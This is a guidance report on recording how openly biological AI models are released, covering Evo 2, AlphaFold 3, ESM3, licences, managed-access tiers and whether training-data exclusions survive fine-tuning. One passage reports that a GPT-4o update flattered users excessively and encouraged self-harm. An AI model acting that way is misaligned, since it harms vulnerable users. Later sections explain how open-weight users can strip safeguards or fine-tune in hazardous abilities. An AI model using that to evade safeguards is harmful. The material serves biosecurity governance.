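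The assessor records the weights' licence separately from the code's. The same weights may come with different terms depending on where someone downloads them. For example, the Arc Institute lists Apache 2.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 weights. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, applies its own licence terms and mentions Apache 2.0 as additional information. The record should therefore include the download site as well as the licence.

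An assessment should also name the base model, if there is one. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical language model, has an Apache 2.0 licence, but its developers built it from Meta's Llama 3.1. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that Llama's licence imposes further conditions on redistribution. HuatuoGPT-o1's developers also restrict clinical and commercial use in an ethics statement, so an assessor who read only the licence would miss those restrictions.

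### Training data

If a paper says only that a model was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a reader can't tell exactly what data the developers used. The archive keeps growing, so an assessor needs its version number or the download date, as well as which entries the developers selected and how they processed them. Without these details, an outsider can build a similar dataset but can't be sure whether a particular protein was in the original. Epoch AI applies the same principle in its earlier database of biological models, which gives the size of the subset when a model was trained on only part of a public dataset.

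Evo 2's developers have published the finished dataset, OpenGenome2, both as raw sequences and as files already processed for training. Arc Institute's *OpenGenome2* page describes it as nearly 9 trillion base pairs of DNA and lists an Apache 2.0 licence. A description accompanying another user's copy on Hugging Face documents the original sources less precisely. It gives a version number for the Genome Taxonomy Database, which supplied genomes of bacteria and similar organisms, but none for the sequences from NCBI, a large public archive in the United States. Outsiders can download the finished dataset, so this gap is less serious than it would be if they had to reconstruct it.

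A model may be trained on more or less data than its dataset contains. OpenGenome2 contains about 8.8 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Brixi and colleagues trained the 40-billion-parameter model on 9.3 trillion and the 7-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion. The larger model was therefore presumably trained on some sequences more than once, and the smaller one on little more than a quarter of the dataset at most. The first phase of training used stretches of 8,192 nucleotides, and the second used progressively longer ones, up to a million. Arc Institute's *opengenome2* page keeps data used only in the second phase in separate folders from data used in the first phase or both, so an outsider can see roughly which data belonged to which phase.

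Fine-tuning data need a separate entry. The Hugging Face page for the Microviridae version of *Evo 2* describes its fine-tuning data only as "a curated dataset" of genomes from that family. An assessor could correctly record the original model's data as open, but would need more evidence to do the same for this version.

Some papers state that data are "available on reasonable request", which leaves the authors to decide who gets them. The assessor records these data as "on request", not "open". An assessor who sends a request adds its date and the answer. If nobody replies, the assessor should record that rather than a refusal.

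### What the developers left out

An outsider can download the data that Evo 2 trained on, but Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, Arc Institute's announcement of the model, gives ethical and safety risks as the reason. A description that someone proposed for Arc Institute's *opengenome2* page says the purpose was "to mitigate dual-use concerns".

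The developers then tested whether the exclusion had worked. The model had high perplexity on sequences from the excluded viruses, meaning it predicted them poorly. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, the developers found no correlation between the model's scores for mutations and how well the mutated proteins worked in laboratory measurements. The developers ran these tests themselves, on the model as they had trained it, so the results don't show whether the exclusion still holds once other people can train the weights further.

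"Open data" means that the public can get the data used to train a model, but the developers may still have left some data out. The record therefore needs one field for whether people can obtain the training data and another for what the developers excluded. Otherwise, readers might take "open data" to mean that the developers took no precautions, or "filtered data" to mean that the dataset is secret.

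Leaving hazardous data out of training also makes it easier to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which doesn't require developers to publish sequences the model never trained on.

The wording of an exclusion needs care because sources may describe it differently. The Arc Institute's announcement refers to pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, which could include bacteria. Brixi and colleagues mention only viruses. The Hugging Face description lists viruses among the dataset's contents. This is consistent with the paper, because OpenGenome2 includes viruses that infect bacteria, but a hasty reader might conclude that nothing was excluded. The safest entry uses the paper's wording, which is the most specific of the three.

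### How one survey scored 45 models

Alkaeed and colleagues used a similar procedure to compare 45 healthcare models. Most of these process medical text or images and are not biological models in the narrower sense. They searched papers, model repositories and the developers' own lists, covering 2019 to September 2026. They included general-purpose models, such as Llama 2, if healthcare developers commonly build on them.

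For each model, they recorded whether the weights were public, gated or withheld, and their licence. If the code and weights had different licences, they recorded the weights' licence, because it governs how people may reuse the model. They scored training code and training data separately, with a middle category for partial or controlled releases. Then they judged each model against version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

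Of the 45 models, 16 had weights under a licence the Initiative had approved, and about half could be downloaded without a gate. Only 15 met both conditions. Of the other 30, 19 were gated and six had no declared licence. No model clearly satisfied the full definition. HuatuoGPT-II came closest, with its weights, training code and data all public, but the models it builds on have their own terms, and the survey left its status unresolved.

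The separate scores are more reliable than some of the survey's generalisations about them. Alkaeed and colleagues write that the models with approved licences come with neither their training code nor enough information about their data. But their table shows that BioBART, a biomedical text model, and Merlin, a medical scan model, have both an approved licence and public training code.

The table also has no columns for inference code or data information, although the Initiative requires both, so a reader can't tell from the table alone why a particular model failed. An assessor who reuses this protocol should add those two columns.

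### Recording "not stated"

An assessor should label part of a release "closed" only when there is evidence that the developer decided not to release it. If a developer never mentions the training data, that isn't enough evidence, because the developer may have published the data somewhere the assessor didn't look, or may be willing to share them.

For licences, the healthcare survey uses "none declared" when a licence is missing and "not applicable" when a model's weights are unavailable. Its columns for training code and data don't separate cases in this way, so a cross might mean that the developer refused to release something or that nobody could find it.

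An empty field can mean different things in Epoch AI's two databases. For the newer one, Epoch AI used a language model to extract information from papers, with stricter instructions. The language model could mark a biological model as unreleased only if the paper explicitly said so, and it had to leave the field empty if the paper didn't describe access. Each entry also needed a supporting quotation. In the earlier database, an empty field for the training dataset means that nobody has filled it in yet, while "Unspecified Unreleased" means that the developers used their own dataset and didn't release it.

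It is clearer to write the status out in words:

- **Open:** the public can obtain the component. The entry includes a working link.
- **Conditional:** people can obtain it if they meet certain conditions, which the entry describes.
- **Closed:** the developer has said that it is not releasing the component, or has clearly withheld it. The entry quotes the evidence.
- **Not stated:** the assessor looked and found no information. The entry lists the places they searched.
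- **Not checked:** nobody has looked yet.
- **Not applicable:** the component doesn't exist, such as fine-tuning data for a model that nobody fine-tuned.

Mistaking "not stated" for "closed" could make a release seem safer than it is. For example, an assessor might report that a model's weights are unavailable when one of its authors has posted them on a personal website. Recording "not stated" gives the next assessor a reason to search again or write to the developer.

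### A release record for Evo 2

The record below treats Evo 2 as a family of checkpoints and marks the points where one of them differs.

| Component | Status | Terms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Open | Apache 2.0, according to the entry for a copy of the repository | PyPI, version 0.6.0; Ecosyste.ms |
| Training code | Open, in a separate program called Savanna | "Open source"; PyPI does not name the licence | Brixi and colleagues; PyPI, version 0.6.0 |
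| Code that prepared the data | Not stated on PyPI | Not stated | PyPI, version 0.6.0 |
| Weights | Open; eight checkpoints, with 1, 7, 20 or 40 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 for the 7-billion version from the Arc Institute; NVIDIA's own terms for the copies it distributes | PyPI, version 0.6.0; Arc Institute; NVIDIA |
| Pretraining data | Open, as raw and processed files | Apache 2.0 | Arc Institute |
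| Data information | Open; sources, amounts and training phases described, but some source versions missing from the description on Hugging Face | Not applicable | Brixi and colleagues, preprint of February 2025; Hugging Face |
| Fine-tuning data (Microviridae version only) | Described; availability not stated | Not stated | Hugging Face |
| Data left out of training | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, for ethical and safety reasons | Not applicable | Brixi and colleagues, preprint of February 2025; Arc Institute |
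| Hosted access | Conditional; NVIDIA's programming interface requires a key | Not stated on PyPI | PyPI, version 0.6.0 |

The record supports the developers' description of the original model as fully open, though a few details still need to be confirmed. The next things to check against the Open Source Initiative's definition are the licence on Savanna and whether the data-preparation code is public. The Microviridae version needs to be classified separately because of its fine-tuning data.

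Anyone who reuses the record should open the links again and add the date of the check to each line. The whole description on Arc Institute's *opengenome2* page was once a 31-byte file that gave only the licence. The page now describes the dataset and directs readers to the paper. An entry saying the data had almost no documentation would have been correct at the time, but without dates it would appear to contradict an entry written now.

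Version numbers matter because a developer can change its licence terms from one model to the next. Alkaeed and colleagues report that the company Paige released Virchow, a model for analysing tissue images, under Apache 2.0, but then released Virchow2 under a licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. An entry that lists only "Virchow, Apache 2.0" could mislead someone planning to use Virchow2.

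When something changes, the assessor should add a new line and keep the old one. If a developer takes down its weights, for example, the old line shows that the public could once download them and that copies may still exist.

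## Classifying partial openness: weights on request, restricted licences and hosted access

The release record marks a component "conditional" if people can obtain it only by meeting certain conditions. The condition might be ticking a box or getting the developer to approve a research plan, which gives the developer much more control. To distinguish such cases, an assessor asks who can obtain a copy of the weights and, separately, what the licence permits people to do with them. "Open" can describe either the access or the licence, which causes much of the confusion.

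A release can be open in who may obtain the weights but restrictive in how they may be used, or the reverse. Anyone could download the weights of the hypothetical enzyme model, but the licence ruled out commercial use. Another developer might send its weights only to laboratories it has approved, but let them use the weights for any purpose, including products. An approved company would have few legal objections to the second arrangement. A biosecurity assessor would usually see the free download as the greater loss of control, whatever its licence.

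### Seven common forms

Most partly open releases take one of these forms or combine several.

| Form of release | Who can obtain a copy | What the terms permit | Does a copy leave the developer's control? | Does anyone check identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through download | Anyone who accepts the terms, sometimes after logging in | Depends on the licence | Yes | Usually not, though the site may record an account |
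| Non-commercial licence | Anyone, unless the developer adds a gate | Non-commercial use | Yes | Not because of the licence |
| Academic-only licence | Anyone, unless the developer checks affiliation | Academic research | Yes | Only if the developer adds a check |
| Weights on request | Applicants whom the developer approves | Often one kind of use, with no onward sharing | Yes | Yes, but the checks vary |
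| Hosted access | Nobody outside the host | Use of the service and its outputs | No | Anything from no check to full vetting |
| Small open model beside a larger closed one | Anyone for the small model, nobody for the large one | Separate terms for each model | Only for the small model | May differ between the models |
| Delayed release | Nobody at first, then whoever the release terms allow | May change on release | Only after the release | May change on release |

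An academic-only licence is easy to confuse with weights on request for academics, because a summary might describe both as "available for academic use". To tell them apart, the assessor can check whether someone with no academic post could download the weights without approval. If so, the restriction exists only in the licence, and the weights are open in the sense that matters for biosecurity.

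A similar test for a click-through gate is whether anyone is ever refused. If everyone who ticks the box gets the file, the public can download the weights, and the right entry is open weights with a note about the gate. The gate may still impose terms that the licence lacks, as the form for Prov-GigaPath does.

A delayed release may give the developer time to test a model or repair a hosted version, but the delay gives no control over the weights once they are out. The record therefore needs a dated line for each stage. Google's AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, may be an example. Google DeepMind (2025) last modified its terms for the model's programming interface in June 2025. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, last modified in December 2025, cover the weights, which Google gives to organisations at its sole discretion. Hosted access seems to have come first,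 but the date a document was last revised doesn't establish when anyone could first obtain the weights.

### AlphaFold 3, from a server to a request form

AlphaFold 3 has been released in several of these forms. When Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented the model in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website and did not have the code or the weights.

GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* describes researchers' complaints that users of the AlphaFold 3 website could choose only from a fixed list of small molecules and could not enter their own drug candidates. The website's licence also excluded commercial use, while Isomorphic Labs reported using the model for drug design with pharmaceutical partners. A host can therefore restrict both who uses a model and which inputs they submit. In this case the input restriction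 frustrated drug researchers, but a host could use the same method to block hazardous requests.

On 11 November 2024, Google DeepMind published the inference code for AlphaFold 3. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that the release included the code and the weights. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3* explained that researchers needed Google's explicit permission to get the weights, although its headline described the model as open-sourced. An assessor who read only that headline, or skimmed The Decoder's report, could easily have recorded AlphaFold 3 as having open weights.

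Applicants for the weights fill in a form with their name, country, organisation, organisational email address and a Google account. They also give a link to the organisation's website or another public page, such as a LinkedIn profile, that confirms the organisation exists. According to Boston University's instructions for its researchers, applicants then answer a single question on a second page about whether they will share the weights with colleagues. They don't have to describe a project. Google decides at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three business days. Boston University tells its researchers to expect an email with a download link in a few hours to a few days.

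These checks connect the weights to a named person and an organisation, but they are light for a tool that might pose a serious risk. They also select users by commercial status rather than by risk. According to Google DeepMind, only non-commercial organisations qualify, including universities, non-profits, government bodies and journalism organisations, so the common summary "academics only" is inaccurate. The rule excludes a small biotechnology company with a harmless project, but would not by itself exclude someone with bad intentions who works at a university.

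Recipients may share the weights only within their organisation, and they may not use the model's outputs to train a similar structure-prediction model. Each weights file contains an identifier specific to the recipient's application, and Google keeps records of who had access, so that it can investigate violations.

The terms for the code have changed since the release. VentureBeat reported a Creative Commons licence, and the request form still gives a non-commercial version of it. Google DeepMind lists Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, for the code in a copy of the repository's front page stored in June 2026. Anyone relying on the form would therefore record a restriction on the code that the repository no longer lists. The weights still have their own terms.

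The correct entry for Google DeepMind's model is now open inference code under Apache 2.0, weights on request for non-commercial use, and hosted access for non-commercial use with a more limited set of molecules than the downloadable version. Google Cloud also documents a version that customers can deploy as an endpoint, an address to which their software sends requests over a public or private connection. This version needs its own line in the record because the terms of the website and the request form may not apply to it.

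None of this shows that Google DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 for biosecurity reasons. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from ASBMB, says that the company never explicitly gave that reason, although it had consulted 50 experts about the model's capabilities and possible risks. The company had been more explicit about AlphaMissense, a model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. It published the code but withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". An assessor should record the developer's stated reason in a separate field. A restriction that protects a business can also hinder misuse, but the developer may drop it once it no longer serves that purpose.

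If others can reproduce the model, as OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview* (2025) aims to do, controlling the original weights also gives Google less control over the capability.

### ESM3 and Apertus 1.5

The company EvolutionaryScale gives customers hosted access to its biological foundation model, ESM3, through a programming interface, and openly provides a smaller downloadable version, ESM3-open, for academic research (Carter and Butchello, 2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*). Epoch AI reports that the training data for ESM3-open exclude certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens.

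"ESM3" refers to models that differ in size, in who can get a copy, and possibly in training data. Epoch AI's statement about filtering covers only the small, open model. An assessor who wrote "ESM3: open weights, filtered data" would attribute that model's weights and filtering to the whole family. The small model needs a line for its weights and data exclusion, and the hosted models need a separate line for their access conditions, with data exclusion marked "not stated" unless a source covers them specifically.

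Leaving hazardous data out of training is one of the few precautions the company can build into a downloadable model like ESM3-open. With a hosted model, it can also supervise how people use it. Testing ESM3-open for hazardous abilities would reveal little about a larger hosted version.

The phrase "for academic research" might mean that the company verifies affiliations or only that the licence forbids other uses, so the assessor should check the licence and the download page on the day of the assessment. The entry should give the licence's name and version for each ESM3 model, since later models may have different terms.

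Apertus 1.5 is a general language model, not a biological one, from a group of Swiss institutions led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. Its release has an unusual combination of terms that an assessor may also meet in biology. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the training datasets are openly available for download, with a public list of their versions and licences. The weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, but the download is gated.

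The gate records that users have agreed to an acceptable-use policy and gives the developers a way to send them updates. Neither purpose requires the developers to verify users' identities. Apache 2.0 also permits redistribution, so someone who has passed the gate could lawfully post the weights on another site, subject to any further restrictions in the acceptable-use policy. The gate therefore helps the developers reach cooperative users, for example with a correction, but is much less effective against someone determined to avoid it.

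Apertus also shows why a restriction on weights has to be read alongside the entry for data. Anyone with the published code, the data and enough computing power could train a similar model without access to the original weights, though the cost makes this unrealistic for most people. The developers trained the first generation on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) using a national supercomputer, then continued with roughly 4 trillion more for the smaller of the two 1.5 models and 2 trillion for the larger. Carter and Butchello make the same point about biological tools: releasing code and data without weights can limit access only if the necessary computation is prohibitively expensive. Many biological models are far smaller than Apertus, and restricting their weights would do little to limit access if the data and training code were public.

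AlphaFold 3 and Apertus 1.5 would both count as "gated" in the healthcare survey by Alkaeed and colleagues. But Google can refuse applicants for the AlphaFold 3 weights, forbids recipients from redistributing them, and can trace a leaked file to an application, whereas the Apertus licence allows redistribution.

### What a licence can and cannot do

A licence gives legal permission to use a model under certain conditions, but the model runs the same way whether or not the user complies. Someone planning a serious crime with a biological model is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of also breaching its licence.

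Developers may struggle to enforce licences even against large organisations. The Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's downloadable language models although the licence prohibited military use. It concludes that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal restrictions on them. The same argument applies to protein models, because the developer cannot see how either kind of model is used on someone else's machine.

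Licences affect organisations that have lawyers, compliance staff and a reputation to protect. The terms for AlphaFold 3 changed how universities store the weights. Arizona State University announced on its help page, *Alphafold 3 Usage on Sol*, that because of the terms it would stop keeping a central copy on its computing cluster. The University of Hong Kong requires each user to request, download and use a personal copy to comply with Google DeepMind's conditions. Both universities seem to read the terms more strictly than the request form implies, since the form mentions sharing within an organisation and has a question about centrally managed clusters.

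This caution has mixed effects on security. Individual requests give Google a record of each user, and a university without a central copy can't accidentally give every account holder access. But there may be more copies on more machines, some of which may be less secure than the cluster was.

A licence may also reduce casual copying. A reputable website would have grounds to remove weights posted in breach of the terms, and an honest researcher would have a reason to refuse a stranger's request for them. Carter and Butchello suggest stricter licence terms on onward sharing for higher-risk tools. At their lowest risk level, an open source licence such as the MIT licence may be enough. At the next level, the licence should allow recipients to share the tool only with identifiable, legitimate users, and at the two highest levels it should forbid sharing. They also recommend clauses that require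 users to keep any built-in safeguards, and suggest that developers of higher-risk tools ask users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it.

An assessor can therefore give a licence some credit when the model's likely users are universities and companies that follow the rules. That credit should be for a specific term, such as a ban on redistribution, and a "non-commercial" clause alone should get almost none.

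### How existing databases record these cases

An assessor using a database entry needs to know whether its labels describe access, licence terms or both. The labels in Epoch AI's older dataset cover both for models with downloadable weights. For other models, Epoch AI distinguishes "API access", where people can use a programming interface and possibly also a website, from "Hosted access (no API)", where they can use only a hosted service. This difference matters for biosecurity because software can send thousands of requests through a programming interface, while a person using a website usually works more slowly.

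The older dataset has no label for weights released on request. Its three labels for open weights all require that the public can download them, which isn't the case for AlphaFold 3. The label "Hosted access (no API)" would cover the server but not the copies that approved researchers hold.

Epoch AI used a language model to fill the newer database and instructed it to apply the label "Open weights" only to weights that are "publicly downloadable". The other labels covered open data, API access and web interfaces, but not weights on request or licence limits. A language model that followed the instructions strictly could mark AlphaFold 3 as having a web interface and leave out the weights. One that followed them less strictly could read a sentence such as "the weights are available to academic researchers" and apply the label "open weights". An assessor should check the database's notes field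 for access conditions that the labels leave out.

The same instructions used "Open source" to mean that the training code is public. AlphaFold 3 would not qualify, because Google DeepMind released only its inference code. The published tags cover inference code and training code separately, so a label in the instructions may not mean the same as a tag in the report.

The instructions' list of safeguards also omits restrictions on who can use the model, although the main text of Epoch AI's report counts these as safeguards. The list covers data curation, evaluation before release, formal risk assessment and technical measures after training. Epoch AI manually checked the entries that reported safeguards, but a model whose only precaution was an application form might not have reached that check. An assessor should therefore look at the access conditions directly, even if the entry for safeguards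 reads "none described".

The openness scale in the International AI Safety Report 2026 goes directly from letting users fine-tune a model through an interface to letting them download its weights, with no separate level for weights shared on request. The standards for full openness can't supply that level, because they don't grade how much control the developer keeps.

### Managed access: NTI's framework

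Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats. They start from a tool's risk and then ask what kind of access suits it, whereas the databases only record what the developer did. Under managed access, the conditions and the checks on users become stricter as the assessed risk rises. The framework is a proposal based on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts and a workshop in September 2025, not on a trial of how well the checks work.

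The developer begins by assigning the tool to one of four risk levels. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help to assess what the tool could contribute to misuse and how likely it is that someone would succeed. Many developers have no such experts, so Carter and Butchello provide misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, and an example for each level:

- **Level 1, very low:** a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules.
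- **Level 2, low:** a general model trained on diverse protein or genomic sequences that applies to many kinds of organism but has no experimental validation.
- **Level 3, medium:** a model that designs variants of a virus commonly used to deliver gene therapy, and that is unlikely to work for other viruses.
- **Level 4, high:** a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data.

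The level can be higher if the developer generated new experimental data for the model, especially about pathogens, if the model can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature, or if it applies to a wide range of organisms. Assessing these features takes judgement, and Carter and Butchello say there are no established best practices for assigning levels.

The developer then chooses whether to give people the full model or offer access through a programming interface with appropriate oversight. The table shows who should have access under each option.

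| Risk level | Full model: code, data and weights | Programming interface with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | All users | All users |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

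From level 2 upwards, a hosted tool needs only the user checks that a full release would need one level lower, because the host keeps the weights, can monitor use and can keep the safeguards in place. The host might notice an unusual number of requests, verify high-volume users again, or refuse a request related to a high-risk pathogen. Some interfaces let users fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, and the host would need to monitor that too. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these methods are underdeveloped, so the lower requirement for hosted tools depends partly on oversight that developers still have to build.

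Next, someone has to check the users, and the checks add up. An "identifiable, legitimate" user has a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a suitable institution or group. Users can show their affiliation with an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation.

To establish that a user also has a reason to access the tool, the developer verifies their identity more thoroughly, by phone or video call or with a government document, and then looks for a connection to science, such as publications, conference participation or an employer with a relevant mission. For the strictest category, the developer also examines the project, using funding documents, evidence of institutional oversight, or a conversation with someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

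Suppose a laboratory has a level 3 model for designing gene therapy vectors, and a researcher at a small institute wants to use it. If the laboratory hosts the model, it can give her access after confirming her email address and affiliation. If she needs the weights, the laboratory should also call her or check an identity document, confirm that she belongs to the scientific community, and ask why she needs them. Her licence would forbid sharing the weights. If neither arrangement suits the laboratory, it could let her work with the weights on a protected system that prevents her from downloading them.

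Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that make synthetic DNA, which already screen their customers. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, those companies often go further than even level 4 of the framework, for example by requesting signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. The framework's lighter checks make some sense, because a DNA company ships physical material while an AI tool produces only a design.

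The framework would be looser than current practice for some models and stricter for others. AlphaFold 3 resembles the example for level 1, although Carter and Butchello don't assign it a level. If it belongs there, there is no biosecurity reason to restrict its weights, which is consistent with the view that Google DeepMind had other reasons. Many general protein and genomic models with freely downloadable weights look more like level 2, so under the framework, people who download those weights should at least identify themselves.

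### Objections to managed access

The academics who build most biological models may have little reason to adopt these forms of managed release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, is generally favourable to NTI's framework but predicts that most such committees will not credit a managed release as an achievement. They took years to give that credit to open source software. Many journals and funders also require open data and tools, and several of the developers whom Carter and Butchello interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold.

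Part of the reply is that few tools would need strict controls. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels, and researchers could still publish a level 2 tool that users must register to download. Carter and Butchello also propose platforms that could give peer reviewers full access to a restricted model. These measures would help more with journals than with promotion committees, which would have to change their own criteria. Until they do, a young researcher who restricts a model may help the field but somewhat harm her own career.

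Hosting also costs money for as long as people use the model. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about fees for cloud computing and for lawyers to draft agreements. Somebody also has to keep verifying users after the student who built the system has left. Large institutions are better placed to do this, and interviewees at United States national laboratories were confident that they could host even very large models and vet their users.

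Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and that many tools share a platform. A shared platform would also be expensive, but it could spread the cost of lawyers, software maintenance and user checks across those tools. Cost is less of an objection to gated downloads, because sites such as Hugging Face can already require users to register and accept a licence. The objection applies mainly to hosted models and to the personal checks at levels 3 and 4. For these, a promise of managed access is credible only if the developer can name who will pay for it.

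Fairness is harder to resolve. Checks for legitimacy tend to favour researchers at established, wealthy institutions, who have a recognised email domain and a list of publications. A capable researcher at a new institute in a poorer country may have neither. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will attract intimidation or funding cuts, and researchers abroad may distrust a platform run by the United States government.

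Carter and Butchello propose accepting several kinds of evidence. One of their interviewees also wanted a person to review the evidence instead of relying on automated checks, and another participant stressed free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Hosting can also make access fairer, because researchers without expensive chips or programming skills can use a hosted model but can't do much with its weights. But researchers who want to inspect the model, or adapt it in ways the host doesn't support, still need the weights and would face the stricter checks. A developer could test whether its own process is fair by comparing approval rates and waiting times across countries.

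Leaks are the main weakness of weights on request. Even if the developer vets applicants carefully, one careless or dishonest recipient can put the weights on the public internet, and nobody can recall them after that. A ban on sharing gives the developer a legal claim against the person responsible, and an identifier in each file, as with AlphaFold 3, may help to find that person. Both measures may also discourage leaks.

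A protected system without downloads offers better control, but it gives the user less freedom and the host more work. A developer can also reduce the risk of a leak by approving fewer people, but this makes the fairness problem worse. For a level 2 tool, where the likely harm is small, some leakage may be tolerable. At level 4, the risk of a leak is a strong reason to prefer hosted access, and an assessor should treat weights on request as a delay and a filter rather than as lasting control.

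### Choosing the entry for a partly open model

The assessor can use this table for each version of a model, starting with what an outsider can do in practice. More than one row may apply, since a developer might host a model and also send its weights to approved applicants.

| What the assessor finds | Entry for the weights | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights without logging in | Open weights | Licence, including any limits on purpose or redistribution |
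| Anyone can download them after logging in or accepting terms | Open weights, gated download | What the gate records, and whether the licence lets users repost the file |
| The terms allow only academic or non-commercial use, but nobody checks | Open weights, restricted licence | The exact restriction; no credit for an identity check |
| The developer decides on each application | Weights on request | Who qualifies, what evidence they give, whether they may share the weights, and whether the files carry identifiers |
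| People can use the model only through a website or programming interface | Hosted access | Checks on users, limits on inputs, monitoring, and whether users can fine-tune the model |
| Approved users can work with the weights but can't download them | Hosted access, protected system | Who runs the system and who approves users |
| A small version is downloadable and a larger one is not | One entry per version | Size, training data and safety tests of each version |
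| The developer has promised a later release | The entry that is correct today | The promised date and terms, with a reminder to check again |
| The developer has withdrawn or tightened access | The new entry, with the old one kept | Dates of both, and the likelihood that earlier copies remain |
| Someone else has posted weights that the developer restricts | The developer's terms, marked "copies in circulation" | Date of discovery; no credit for the restriction, and no link to the copy |

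## What open weights change in the risk

Most entries in that table depend on whether a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five properties of models whose weights the public can download, drawn from work by Kapoor and colleagues. More people can get the model, customise it, and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't take it back or monitor how people use it.

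### The five properties and the assessor's questions

Open weights give more people access to a model's capability, because anyone with an internet connection can download the file without having an application reviewed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, although highly motivated people remain a concern. But one skilled person can alter a model and post the new version for others to use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people already share open-weight models modified for harmful uses. An assessor who asks how much skill misuse requires should therefore consider people who can only run a model that someone else has altered.

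Customisation makes it harder to establish what a model can do, because the same kind of fine-tuning that improves a model for enzyme research could also add a hazardous ability. Tests of the released version don't cover abilities added later. Most evaluation methods were designed for closed models, which outsiders can't alter as freely. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four practices for open-weight models. Its review of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 found that only one met all four and most met none.

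Running a model locally changes the cost of using it. Users of a hosted service don't have to buy hardware, but the service may charge for each request or limit the number of requests. Someone who runs a model locally needs a suitable machine, but can then make thousands of predictions for little more than the price of electricity. Many protein models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so hardware is less of a barrier to using them than to using a large language model.

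When an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer, the developer cannot monitor its use and has no accounts to inspect or ban, so it cannot detect or stop misuse. Anthropic, by contrast, said that it had banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse, after it emerged that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, this came to light partly because Anthropic runs Claude on a closed system that it oversees.

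Finally, the developer can't withdraw the release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Taking down a model's official page can still be worthwhile, because it makes the model much harder to find.

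The assessor's remaining question is whether outsiders can check the developer's claims. Open weights make this easier, and much of the evidence below exists only because researchers could download a model and test it themselves.

### Why a biological model cannot refuse a request

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon has to ask in words, and the chatbot replies in words, so its developer can train it to refuse such requests.

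Most biological models have no way to express a refusal. A user gives a protein model a string of amino acids, and the model returns a score, a shape or another string. The input also doesn't reveal what the user intends, because a vaccine designer and someone planning an attack might enter the same protein.

A host can still screen inputs with a separate program, but Casper and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can easily disable any safeguard outside the model.

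For a downloadable biological model, the main remaining safeguards are restricting who gets the weights and choosing what goes into the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls data exclusion "the safeguard of choice" for biological models and gives Evo 2 and ESM3-open as examples. It cites ESM3's developers, who found that the exclusion made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins.

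Exclusion leaves legitimate virologists with a poorer tool. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique that might lessen this problem. During training, the developer confines the knowledge behind a hazardous ability to a small part of the model, then removes that part before release. The developer would then have a reduced model for the public and a complete one for trusted users.

### Whether data exclusion survives a download

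Evo 2's developers showed that their data exclusion worked in the model as they trained it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, October 2025) examined whether it would still work after someone altered the weights. The paper introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

BioRiskEval tests how well models predict viruses' genetic sequences, the effects of mutations, and the severity of infection in laboratory animals. The sequence test uses about 10 million sequences, and the mutation test uses about 156,000 mutations from 16 sets of laboratory measurements. The severity test has only 369 examples, so it provides weaker evidence.

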